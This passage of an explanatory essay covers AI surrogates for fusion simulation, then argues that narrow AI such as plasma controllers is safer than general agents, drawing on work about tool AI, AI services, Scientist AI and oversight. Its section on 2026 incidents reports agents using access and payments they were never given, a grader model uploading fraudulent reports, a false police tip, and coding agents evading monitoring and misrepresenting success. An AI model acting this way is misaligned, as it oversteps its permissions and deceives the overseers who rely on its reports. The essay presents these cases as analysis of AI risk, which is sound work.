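times faster. The team's figures imply that turbulence had taken up about 98–99% of the running time. The remaining one or two per cent then set the limit, and even an instant turbulence model would hardly have helped further.

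These figures also leave out the work of producing the training data, which is worthwhile only if researchers use the surrogate heavily. Agnello, Brooks and colleagues point out in *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy* (2026) that by the time researchers have assembled a training set, they have often found their answer by conventional methods.

A network trained on QuaLiKiz also reproduces its simplifications. GyroSwin learns from the more complete code instead, and its accuracy is promising. Paischer's team trained its largest version on 241 simulations and tested it on eleven others. Its typical error in heat flow was about 18 for plasmas within the range of the training data and 26 for plasmas outside it. A simplified method of the QuaLiKiz type had errors of 89 and 95 respectively, and predicting no heat flow would give an error of about 120.

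The test was fairly easy because all the plasmas were strongly turbulent and simulated with the same code. GyroSwin also leaves out turbulence driven by electrons, and its errors build up as it steps forward in time. *AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified treatment of electrons for stellarators, which are ring-shaped machines with twisted magnetic fields.

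### How TORAX joins the pieces

A plasma simulation also has to account for heating, fuelling and electric current. TORAX, an open-source simulator from Google DeepMind, brings these together. It divides the plasma into nested shells and calculates how the temperature of the nuclei, the temperature of the electrons, the density and the current change in each. In simplified form, the equation for heat is

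(3/2)·∂(nT)/∂t = Q − (1/r)·∂(r·q)/∂r

where n is the density, T the temperature, r the distance from the plasma's centre, Q the heating and q the outward flow of heat. A shell warms up when it gains more heat than it passes on.

At each time step, TORAX sends the current state of the plasma to separate modules. One module returns the heat flow q, and others return parts of the heating Q, such as the heat from fusion. TORAX then solves all the equations together to find the next state. The networks from van de Plassche's team can serve as the turbulence module, and other surrogates can serve as other modules if they accept the right inputs and return the right outputs. The first release, described in *TORAX* (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024), had a surrogate only for turbulence. The developers planned to add others, such as surrogates for heating, radiation and the plasma's edge.

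On a single 48-core computer, TORAX simulated 80 seconds of ITER's start-up in 6.5 to 22 seconds, plus up to 16 seconds of preparation. It advanced in two-second steps; faster events would need shorter steps and take longer to simulate. TORAX agreed with RAPTOR, an established simulator, to within about 1% for a steady plasma and 5% for a changing one. Both comparisons used fixed values in place of the turbulence networks, so they tested how TORAX solves its equations, not how well the networks work inside it.

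Fast simulation is useful because planning an experiment means trying many settings. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* describes using TORAX and reinforcement learning to search for good ways to run SPARC, the tokamak the company is building in Massachusetts. It compares this to planning the fuel, route and timing of a long flight.

*TokaGrad* (2026), which presents a rival simulator, warns that when models are joined, small inconsistencies in one module can spread and substantially change the final plasma. If a turbulence model slightly underestimates heat loss, the simulated plasma gets hotter, and the fusion module then adds more heat. Surrogates therefore need to be tested together as well as separately.

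### Why predictions fail outside the training range

A neural network learns by fitting its outputs to examples. Nearby examples constrain its predictions within the range of the data, but nothing constrains them outside that range, because an ordinary network has no built-in physical laws that its predictions must obey.

Van de Plassche's networks, for instance, were trained on temperature gradients between 0 and 14 in the standard units. If a simulation produces a gradient of 20, the software substitutes a value near the limit. This prevents wild outputs, but the result then describes a plasma with a smaller gradient than the simulated one. Users can check afterwards whether a simulation left the training range.

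That check is easy only because the training data filled a regular grid, and grids quickly become too large to compute as inputs are added. Ho's team wanted five more inputs. Even three values of each would have multiplied the grid by 3⁵, or 243, to more than 70 billion points. The team instead took about 34 million points from JET experiments, which kept the computation manageable but left the edges of the training range unclear. To find those edges, the researchers trained several networks from different starting points and treated differences between their predictions as a warning. This helps, but networks trained on the same data can also produce the same wrong answer.

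Agnello and colleagues stress that many models make overconfident predictions outside the range of their training data, and that they may miss sudden changes in how a plasma behaves. In a famous example from 1982, physicists discovered that a plasma heated above a certain power can suddenly jump from its ordinary state, called L-mode, to one that holds heat much better, called H-mode. A network trained only on L-mode plasmas would have no examples of this jump.

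Physicists took more than 40 years to predict the required power. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a team in Lausanne did so by combining simulations, theory and data from existing tokamaks. Their model predicts that ITER will need at least 43 of its 73 megawatts of heating. It predicts that SPARC will need 26 megawatts, but SPARC is expected to have 25. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) describes another option for SPARC, which is to aim for net energy in L-mode with its magnets at full strength. Researchers will have to run SPARC to find out which route works.

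*Deep-Learning based surrogate models for plasma exhaust simulations* (2026) notes that surrogates trained on simulations can cover conditions that no machine has reached. This gives them an advantage over models trained on past experiments, but nobody has checked the simulation code against experiments in those conditions.

Laser fusion shows how large the resulting error can be. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recalled that about sixty years ago one of its researchers used a pencil and a one-dimensional model to predict that fusion would need about 1,000 joules of laser energy. The laboratory's National Ignition Facility needed two million in 2022. A surrogate for his model would have produced the same wrong answer faster.

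### The shortage of usable data

Griffin and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and identified four uses of AI in fusion:

- **Simulation:** building surrogates and combining them in simulators such as TORAX.
- **Experiments and operation:** choosing settings, predicting disruptions and controlling the plasma.
- **Data:** cleaning up noisy measurements and estimating missing ones.
- **Supporting technology:** searching for new materials and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

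AI can estimate a missing measurement because different sensors often respond to the same changes in the plasma. A model can learn from past experiments what one sensor usually reads when the others show a given pattern. This could keep a reactor running after heat or radiation damages a sensor. But the estimate depends on the sensors' readings still being related in the same way, so it is least reliable when the plasma behaves in a way those experiments didn't cover.

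In the search for materials, AI can screen far more combinations of elements than a laboratory could make. Agnello's team cites work at Microsoft that took weeks instead of years to search for strong alloys that do not become highly radioactive. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States used AI and a supercomputer to look for alloys that resist heat and radiation. Laboratories still have to make and test the candidates from both searches.

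All four uses need data. The experts Griffin's team interviewed said the field has plenty of recordings, but little of the data is ready for AI. JET ran for 40 years, but most of its data are raw and unvalidated, meaning that nobody has corrected the sensor errors or marked the important events. Releasing the data may require the agreement of several European organisations. One expert called the archive a "stranded asset". Existing well-validated datasets may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand experiments.

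The available data also tend to cover similar conditions. Because of the cost, scientists avoid experiments that are likely to fail, so models have few examples of the failures they should predict. Simulation data have a similar gap, because physicists usually run a code to answer one question rather than to cover a wide range of inputs. Much useful knowledge is recorded in logbooks, including notes about faulty equipment that would explain odd readings.

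The study makes eight recommendations, mainly for Britain and mostly for projects that funders could carry out within one or two years. Its main proposals are to:

- open at least 30% of JET's experimental data by 2028;
- expand the open archive of MAST, a British tokamak, to include its successor, and pay at least five data engineers for two years;
- hold a competition to predict disruptions in new experiments, not just past ones;
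- modernise important simulation codes so that they run on AI chips and can easily produce training data;
- fund surrogates with proper documentation and published training data.

The others cover AI-assisted labelling of data, recording experts' knowledge of difficult codes, and a test of how well language models understand fusion. The proposed competition would be especially valuable, since a model that fits data from old disruptions may fail on a new campaign. The essay does not estimate how many years any of this would save. Google DeepMind has an interest in the outcome, because better public data and codes would help its own fusion work.

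Agnello and colleagues are more cautious about AI itself. Their paper came out of an April 2025 discussion among 29 people from universities, public laboratories and companies. They argue that some fusion problems do not suit AI, that no single model will solve fusion, and that learned models should add to physical understanding, not replace it. Griffin's team thanks Agnello among the experts who helped, so the two groups' agreement about poor data is not fully independent.

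Griffin's team focuses on data that exist but that AI developers cannot easily use, a problem that money and agreements could largely fix. Agnello's team adds that some of the most important data do not exist, because very few facilities can produce them. Opening the whole JET archive would not supply those data.

### What computation cannot replace

Damage from neutrons is the clearest example. Fusion neutrons carry about 14 million electronvolts, while most data on radiation damage come from fission reactors, whose neutrons carry less than two million. In a fusion power station, neutrons could knock each atom in the most exposed metal out of place many times a year. They also create helium inside the metal, which can make it swell and turn brittle. Nobody can safely extend the fission data to predict how long a component will last.

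A neutron source called IFMIF-DONES, under construction in Granada, Spain, should help to fill the gap. It will be expensive to run and able to test only a limited number of samples for years. AI could save whole rounds of testing by suggesting the alloy, dose and temperature from which researchers would learn the most. But if a sample needs two years in the beam, AI can't shorten that time. Designers also can't yet tell materials scientists exactly what a material must withstand, because that depends on the reactor's design, which in turn depends on which materials are available.

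Tritium supply is another physical limit, because a plant has to breed its tritium from lithium. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power for a year would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium. Each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron to replace it. Some neutrons escape or hit other materials, so the lithium blanket around the plasma needs a substance that multiplies neutrons. Surrogate models can help engineers arrange these materials, but a working blanket must also release the tritium, carry away heat and survive the neutrons. Developers are still at an early stage. Commonwealth Fusion Systems joined a UK Atomic Energy Authority programme on breeding tritium in July 2026, according to the company's *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026).

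Construction has caused much of the delay at ITER. In a presentation on the project's new schedule, Becoulet blames late deliveries, quality problems, issues with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Faster plasma simulation would have prevented few of these. Other kinds of AI might help. Simon McIntosh of ITER said at the April workshop that AI could already support construction decisions and possibly speed up construction. Another speaker described using laser scans to track progress on site. These uses are promising, but ITER has not yet reported how much time they save.

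Licensing takes time because a regulator has to examine evidence about a particular machine. Simulations can help a developer prepare that evidence, but the regulator may still ask for physical tests. AI could even add to the work. Agnello's team is unsure whether fusion machine operators will accept AI in direct control of a plasma, given the problems of trust and assurance.

Fusion also needs a lot of money, and cheaper simulation saves little of it directly. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says it has raised $4 billion. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company's latest round, of $1 billion, was the largest for any fusion company since its own 2021 round. ITER's new schedule added €5 billion to the project's cost, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.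 Cheaper simulation could save much more if it led to a smaller or simpler machine.

### Current schedules

In August 2026, Shankland wrote for Commonwealth Fusion Systems that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". The company plans to start with a low-power plasma and raise the power in steps until the energy gain passes 1. It expects its first power plant, ARC, to follow in the early 2030s, and Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts of ARC's output. ITER (2024) gives the dates for the international project, and Griffin's team gives the target for STEP, the British government's planned fusion power station.

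| Project | Purpose | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Show net fusion energy | First plasma within months of August 2026 |
| ARC | Sell electricity | Early 2030s |
| ITER | Research at power-station scale | Research from 2034, full magnetic energy in 2036, deuterium–tritium fuel in 2039 |
| STEP | Put fusion electricity on the British grid | Early 2040s |

AI is least likely to bring forward SPARC's first plasma, because most of the remaining work is physical. It could still help the team learn more from each experiment afterwards. When ITER starts research depends mainly on assembly. Projects that are still choosing their designs, such as STEP, have more to gain. These dates are targets, and fusion projects tend to miss their targets. ITER's 2016 plan scheduled first plasma for 2025 and the use of deuterium–tritium fuel for 2035.

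### How much sooner fusion could arrive

The formula for speeding up a simulation also works for a whole programme. Take a purely illustrative case, in which a fusion programme lasts 20 years and 30% of that time goes on work that AI makes ten times faster. The rest takes as long as before. The new total is

20 × (0.7 + 0.3/10) = 20 × (0.7 + 0.03) = 14.6 years

The saving is a worthwhile 5.4 years, but no speed-up of that 30% can bring the total below 14 years. Making the work a thousand times faster instead of ten would save only about seven more months. The share of the programme that AI can speed up therefore matters far more than the speed-ups of individual surrogates. The 30% is an assumption, because nobody has measured that share for a real fusion programme.

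The example also assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. If engineers refine a plasma model while a factory spends six years making magnets, finishing the model early won't get the magnets made any sooner, and the time saved could be close to zero.

Supporters of AI can reasonably reply that better design may also remove some of the slow work. A reliable simulation could show that a planned experiment is unnecessary, or that a simpler machine would do, so the 70% is not fixed. If the programme in the example skipped a three-year test machine, the total would fall from 14.6 years to 11.6, below the supposed minimum of 14. Agnello's team thinks that AI combined with powerful computers and automated laboratories could shorten a new material's path to approval to a few years.

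The reply is most convincing when engineers choose between variants of something they have already tested. It is weaker for a first machine of its kind, because skipping a test means trusting predictions outside the range of the data. Commonwealth Fusion Systems extensively simulated the new superconducting magnets that SPARC depends on, but it still built and tested large prototypes in 2021 and 2024.

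## Why a narrow system is expected to be less dangerous

The safety case for using narrow AI in fusion research depends on the claim that people are less likely to lose control of a system that can do only one kind of work. This is separate from the energy case, since shortening a fusion programme by a few years would justify narrow AI even if it were no safer. Most of the reasoning for the safety claim comes from three works, published in 2012, 2019 and 2025, which differ on where to limit the system.

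### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tools versus agents*, a post from the debate that followed, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system use data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool reports it to a person, along with its likely effects and other options that score well.

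Karnofsky's example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but only displays them. The difference between displaying a plan and carrying it out matters most when the highest-scoring action is terrible. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that looks for ways to prevent human suffering and finds two, killing everyone and curing all disease. A tool would list both, and a person would pick the cure.

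Human review works as a safeguard only if a person has enough time to read the system's suggestions. A surrogate model that suggests heating settings for tomorrow's experiment leaves that time, so it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The learned controller on the TCV tokamak doesn't qualify because it sets coil voltages 10,000 times a second, too fast for a person to review.

A tool doesn't have to be narrow either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered Karnofsky the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where one of his names for the idea was "Google Maps AGI". A general tool raises worries that a route planner does not. Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that only answers questions might manipulate its users, and that people could misuse even one that worked perfectly. There is also pressure to let tools act, as the essay's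 title suggests.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a bounded job. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services, so he sees no compelling reason to build a general agent. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) explains the idea with a future version of Google Translate. It might handle hundreds of languages and complicated puns, but it would not try to take over the world, or even to become a better translator. Similarly, a service that runs election campaigns could not be used to design a rocket.

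Drexler argues that engineering design, one of his examples, divides into smaller tasks that don't require an agent, and that human oversight adds value to the result. Fusion simulation already works roughly like this. The simulator TORAX, for instance, uses separate modules for turbulence and heating, and engineers decide what to do with the output.

Drexler argues that engineers can bound a system's task without bounding what it knows. A translator, for example, works better if it knows a great deal about the world. He also devotes a chapter to the "ample risks" of AI services, which could empower bad actors or help people build dangerous agents. People solve problems that have few past examples by using common sense drawn from many fields, and Alexander wasn't sure that services could do this without becoming agents. ITER's first full-power experiments will be a problem of this kind.

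### Scientist AI limits agency, not breadth

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence covers knowledge and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. On this view, making a system narrow is a way to limit its intelligence.

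The paper's own proposal, called Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence. It removes the goals and restricts the system's actions to estimating probabilities. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, D. Another estimates the probability that Y is the answer to a question X by averaging over those theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D)

where the sum runs over the theories T. Suppose two theories could explain why a plasma disrupted, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The likelier theory gives a 20% chance of another disruption at lower power, and its rival gives 80%. The system should then answer 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The theories and the data fix that number, which leaves no room to choose an answer for the effect it would have on the reader. A real network would only approximate it, though Bengio and colleagues expect more computing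 power to bring it closer.

A Scientist AI would not be limited to one subject. It would take questions about tokamaks, elections or explosives, and its designers hope it will speed up research across the sciences. Its safeguard is that it would not act, whereas the tearing controller on the DIII-D tokamak does act and is safeguarded by being narrow. The two safeguards therefore leave different risks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask a Scientist AI for help with a weapon, or turn it into an agent by carrying out its answers, and that technical measures alone would not prevent this. A magnetic controller cannot answer questions at all. It is also a working technology, while the Scientist AI paper sets out a research plan.

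They think narrow agents "might be operated safely" if their abilities are limited enough, and they recommend also confining the agents' actions to the task. They also warn that several narrow systems could collude. Drexler considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt, at least among systems that only answer questions. PACMAN, the control framework on DIII-D, happens to make collusion harder because its controllers cannot exchange data within a stage.

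### Five reasons, tested on a plasma controller

These works and Aguirre's essay suggest five reasons to expect less danger from a plasma controller, only some of which depend on the controller being narrow.

| Reason | What it depends on | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible actions | Present engineering | Connecting the controller to more equipment |
| No model of people to deceive or persuade | Narrow training data | Building the controller from a language model |
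| No aims outside the task | Narrowness in a controller, lack of agency in a predictor | Training for broader goals over longer periods |
| No ability to improve itself or build other systems | Narrowness, plus the engineers' choice to keep the network fixed | Letting it learn during operation, or linking it to tools that build AI |
| Outputs that people can check against physics | The subject matter and good sensors | Using it where nobody can measure the result |

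The TCV network outputs only 19 numbers, one voltage for each coil, so any fault inside it can only produce wrong voltages. These could drive the plasma into the wall and damage an expensive machine, but the reaction would then stop as the plasma cooled. This protection comes from what the network is connected to, so a frontier language model connected only to those 19 coils would have equally few actions. Even a tiny network could do much more if it were connected to a laboratory's whole computer system.

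The network also learned only from simulated magnetics. Its training data described coil currents, magnetic fields and plasma shapes, and included nothing about operators, language or institutions. The network's errors could still mislead operators, but to deceive them it would need some representation of what they believe, and nothing in this training would have led it to form one.

This protection comes from narrow knowledge, and a system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. For example, a laboratory could adapt a large language model to do nothing except plan plasma experiments, but the model would still retain a great deal of knowledge about people, including those reading its plans. A product called "fusion AI" may therefore lack this protection, and a buyer would have to ask what its developers trained it on to find out.

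Whether a system has goals depends on how engineers trained it. Bengio and colleagues test for a goal by asking whether the system prefers some outcomes to others. A classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does, and so does a chess program, which favours winning. By this test, DIII-D's tearing predictor has no goal, because it learned to match past experiments. The controller has the goal of keeping pressure high and the likelihood of tearing low. The predictor's lack of agency makes it less dangerous, but the controller's safety has to come from the narrowness of its goal.

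An agent can achieve almost any goal more reliably if it stays switched on and gains resources, so the usual worry is that a capable agent might pursue survival and power whatever its original purpose. A plasma controller lacks the means to do so because its inputs don't describe an off switch and its outputs don't affect one.

It also has a very short horizon. On TCV, each reward counted for 0.99 times as much as the one a tenth of a millisecond earlier. If every step earned the same reward, the total value of the future would be

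1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 steps' worth

which is 10 milliseconds. A reward a tenth of a second away counted for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004% of an immediate one. Training of this kind gives no weight to plans that would pay off next week. Engineers could choose a longer horizon, and a controller that ran a whole power station would need one.

Reward tampering, in which an AI system gains control of its own reward, is not possible during an experiment because only the finished network runs on the tokamak, and nothing there calculates a reward. Drexler argues more generally that reinforcement learning does not have to produce a system that seeks rewards, although he adds that systems trained this way remain potentially dangerous. A controller can also fail badly while optimizing exactly the goal its designers gave it.

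A plasma controller cannot write software or train another network, because it was not trained to. Its parameters stay fixed during an experiment only because engineers chose to fix them. PACMAN improves when its users retrain models between discharges. Drexler similarly expects AI services to improve through a separate research and development process, but he also expects AI to automate that process. A laboratory could then build better AI with little human help even if every tool in it were narrow. A single controller is safer because it cannot improve itself, but a large collection of linked tools might be able to.

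Whether engineers can check a system's output against physical measurements has little to do with how narrow the system is. Engineers on the TCV tokamak could measure how far the plasma's edge was from its target, and they could have tested a general system's commands the same way. The check works because a plasma produces measurements within milliseconds. It is much weaker for a surrogate model that predicts how a reactor wall will age over ten years, even though that model may be just as narrow.

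*Keep the Future Human* sets a stricter standard. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions, and he wants guaranteed limits on what any autonomous part can do. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of failure, with a reason to believe it. He hopes mathematical proofs will eventually supply such guarantees for complex AI systems, though they now work only for short programs and simple properties.

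A plasma controller could meet part of this standard fairly soon. Engineers could plausibly prove that a short program never passes on a command above the maximum beam power, whatever the network outputs. Guaranteeing that the controller will avoid disruptions is much harder. To be reasonably confident that its failure rate was below 1%, engineers would need about 300 consecutive successful experiments under the conditions in which they planned to use it. A controller that failed 1% of the time would have a just under 5% chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰). The tearing controller's published record on DIII-D is far shorter than that. There is already a good case that people can keep a plasma controller under control, but nobody has shown that one is reliable enough for a power station.

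### What general agents did in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of general agents that had acted without permission. OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI often learned of them months later.

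Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by its Claude models. The models ran commands on a server, accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

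An AI model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that a spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives. To send the tip, the model needed an internet connection and some idea of how a witness writes, and the TCV controller has neither.

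*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the testing organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because it includes only incidents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found that about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success.

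This evidence supports the worry about broad agents, but it can't isolate the effect of narrowness. The agents had wide knowledge, pursued goals and could reach many outside systems, and any of these could explain why they behaved differently from a plasma controller. A broad system that only answered questions could not have made the payment either. The developers were also looking for this kind of misconduct, while nobody has reason to look for fraud in a magnetic controller.

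The most serious cases at Anthropic show why a narrow goal is not enough. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Because of a misunderstanding, the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that the models had been trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout and had not tried to hide the evidence. In some cases they had tried to stop. The models caused harm while pursuing a narrow task because they had broad abilities and an open connection.

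A fusion laboratory should limit a controller's knowledge and connections as well as its goal, and check that the limits are in place. A general agent told to do only fusion research would have a narrow goal but few of the other protections.

OpenAI's incidents also show why a reliable check matters. In the hospital-data case, an AI grader marked some of the agent's responses correct. Forlini reports that Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the Scientist AI paper, has suggested that graders like this one rewarded earlier cheating because they failed to detect it. A tokamak's magnetic sensors are harder to fool, although a training reward can still omit something engineers care about.

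### The argument from waiting

Choosing narrow systems over AGI means postponing whatever only AGI could do, even if narrow systems are safer. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that delay because a catastrophe would be permanent, whereas "almost everyone" could still enjoy the benefits of a safe AGI built later.

A simple calculation shows what this argument needs. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if people build AGI soon, and q the chance if they wait. Let L be the number of lives lost in a catastrophe, and D the number lost because cures arrive later. Waiting saves more lives than it costs if

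(p − q) · L > D

Cancer kills almost ten million people a year. If AGI would end those deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would result in about 100 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive today would kill eight billion people, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points. If AGI would prevent all deaths, about 60 million a year, the threshold would be 7.5 points. Both assumptions are very generous to AGI. The threshold would be much lower if we also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent.

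Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. If that is right, the risk is large enough for waiting to be worthwhile, but whether it is depends on how far waiting lowers the risk, from p to q. If ten years pass without better safety methods, or if only the careful developers wait, the delay leads to deaths and does little to reduce the risk. The argument therefore supports a pause with a serious safety programme much more strongly than a pause alone.

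### The cost of delay

People who want faster progress argue that going too slowly is the greatest danger, because people will die in the meantime. Tristan Harris, who disagrees with them, calls this the "invisible graveyard" argument in an interview published by the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit group. The phrase "almost everyone" does have a weakness here, because someone who dies in the sixth year of a ten-year wait gets nothing from a cure in the tenth.

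Aguirre replies that even the best medical advances would be of little use if AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society, and that people equipped with AI tools should try to solve medical problems first. The first argument is only as strong as the estimate of risk behind it. The second doesn't depend on that estimate, because if narrow AI produces most of the cures, fewer people die waiting for the rest.

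Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, develops that case in the interview with Harris. She says specialised models built on carefully chosen data are producing the current medical advances, such as detecting breast cancer in scans and predicting whether a drug will be toxic. She also argues that intelligence is not the main shortage in medicine. Medical knowledge has grown enormously, but the number of new treatments regulators approve has stayed roughly flat.

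She adds that companies will spend more than $540 billion in 2026 on building superintelligence and its infrastructure, while the US National Cancer Institute gets $7.2 billion a year. The cancer budget is small by comparison, but that doesn't mean AI took the money from cancer research. Much of the AI spending pays for computing that also serves ordinary commercial products.

Her argument about cancer applies poorly to fusion, for a reason she gives herself. She says that progress in physics, where the basic rules are known, does rise with AI capability. Biology has no such rules for an AI to work from. Someone could therefore accept her argument about cancer and still expect a general system to be very good at fusion.

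*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophical paper, examines whether superintelligence would solve major human problems. It rejects the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees each have abilities that suit their own lives, and more of every ability would not necessarily help them. A useful superintelligence would need abilities that suit human problems and timescales. The paper finds that enthusiasts rarely explain how "better" scientific creativity or wisdom would end poverty or global warming. It concludes that the expected benefits don't justify substantial risks, such as making climate change worse now in the hope that a future superintelligence will fix it.

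Part of the argument relies on the weaknesses of earlier AI systems and quickly became outdated. A more lasting point is that anyone who says superintelligence will deliver fusion should be able to explain which delays it would remove, and how. However, the paper does not argue for narrow AI, and it accepts that human-level AGI could be valuable enough to justify some risk.

In the earlier example of a twenty-year programme, doing without general AI would delay fusion by about seven months at most if general systems could speed up only the work that narrow tools already speed up. The delay would be more than three and a half years if general systems could also make the three-year test machine unnecessary and narrow tools could not. Solar, wind and fission could supply electricity in the meantime, perhaps at a higher price, whereas a patient waiting for a cure may have no substitute.

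## Whether a narrow fusion system does only what was intended

A narrow AI system can stay under control and still do something nobody wanted, because it does what its designers specified, and they may have left something out. People on an AI safety forum once argued over this problem, using a fusion plant as an example.

### Water in, helium and electricity out

The thought experiment began as a safety proposal. Designers draw a boundary around one region, such as a warehouse full of robotic construction equipment, rather than giving an AI a goal that covers the whole world. They write a short program that describes a fusion plant from the outside, as something that takes in water and gives out helium and electricity. The AI then looks for actions that would make the real warehouse behave like that program. Since it plans only for the inside of the warehouse, it should have no reason to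 interfere with anything else.

One critic asked why the AI would build a fusion plant at all, when a battery and a leaking balloon also give out electricity and helium. Designers can fix this particular fault by requiring a full year of output at a plant's scale. Supplying one gigawatt for a year takes about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, and lithium batteries holding that much would weigh roughly 35 million tonnes.

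Harms beyond the boundary are harder to fix. A real fusion plant leaks some radiation, which might be negligible or dangerous, but the program counts only water, helium and electricity, so the AI would have no reason to prefer a well-shielded design to a cheaper one that irradiated the neighbours. The designers can add a limit on radiation, but then they also need limits on toxic chemicals, waste heat and stray magnetic fields that disrupt nearby electronics. Each limit deals with a harm that somebody has already thought of, and the critic complained that this pushes the work back onto people.

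Fusion researchers have already met small versions of this problem. Adishchev's team added a bonus to a controller's reward because the controller could otherwise have scored well without moving the plasma off the wall. They noticed that gap in advance, but their task had only a few aims, and a whole plant has thousands.

### Splitting the work into tasks people can check

A defender of the idea suggested splitting the work into smaller requests. People would ask for a reactor design that will probably work, then for a power substation of given dimensions, then for robots to assemble one subsystem from containers of parts. People and other AI models would check each result. To keep the human checkers alert, another model would add sabotaged work to the queue, much as airport screeners occasionally see a digitally inserted gun. The defender thought that about ten fusion designs were viable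 and mainly needed thousands of person-years of engineering, and that AI could cut the labour by a factor of a thousand.

The critic replied with examples of small tasks that could go wrong. A robot told to move a box across a laboratory might do so by setting off a nearby explosive, damaging the box. A robot told to loosen a stuck bolt might brace a crowbar against a vacuum chamber and bend the chamber enough to make it leak. It might also dissolve the bolt with a chemical whose residue gives off toxic gas during a later task. The chemical is the hardest case for the defender to answer, because each task could pass its own check. The critic argued that someone supervising an AI has to rule out every insane plan, rather than just find one sane plan as they would if they were doing the job themselves.

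The example of the explosive is less convincing. The defender pointed out that a robot trained mainly to imitate people would not use explosives unless people did so in its training data. The critic accepted that imitation gives "a fair bit of safety", but only when the system is about as skilled as a human. The TCV and DIII-D controllers would not have this protection because they learned by trial and error, but they can take only a few actions, none of which involves explosives.

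How much labour remains after checking is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an AI does a task s times faster than people, and specifying and checking the task takes a share c of the time it used to take. The overall speed-up is

1 / (1/s + c)

If AI does the work 1,000 times faster but checking takes 10% of the original time, the whole job goes only about ten times faster. Even a 500-fold gain would require checking to take no more than a thousandth of the original time. Nobody in the discussion had measured the share of time that checking takes, which must be far larger for the ageing of an alloy than for the shape of a plasma. The defender conceded that the largest savings would come from routine construction and from copying a design that already works, not necessarily from building the first one.

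### Harm without deception

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used a medical example to argue that a narrow system could be deadly. He imagined an extremely capable AI that designs drugs, knows only human biology and epidemiology, and has the goal of reducing human mortality fifty years from now. Its drugs must pass regulatory approval, which the designers have encoded as a few years of trials with no deaths and some improvement in health. A drug that was harmless during the trials but later killed or sterilised people would satisfy both the approval test and the goal, because a much smaller population would have fewer deaths in the fiftieth year.

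Some readers thought the example was unfair because mortality normally means deaths divided by population, so a smaller population does not in itself lower it. Another reader objected that an AI able to forecast the whole human population is not very narrow. Changing the definition of mortality would fix this goal, but it would not show that the next goal was safe.

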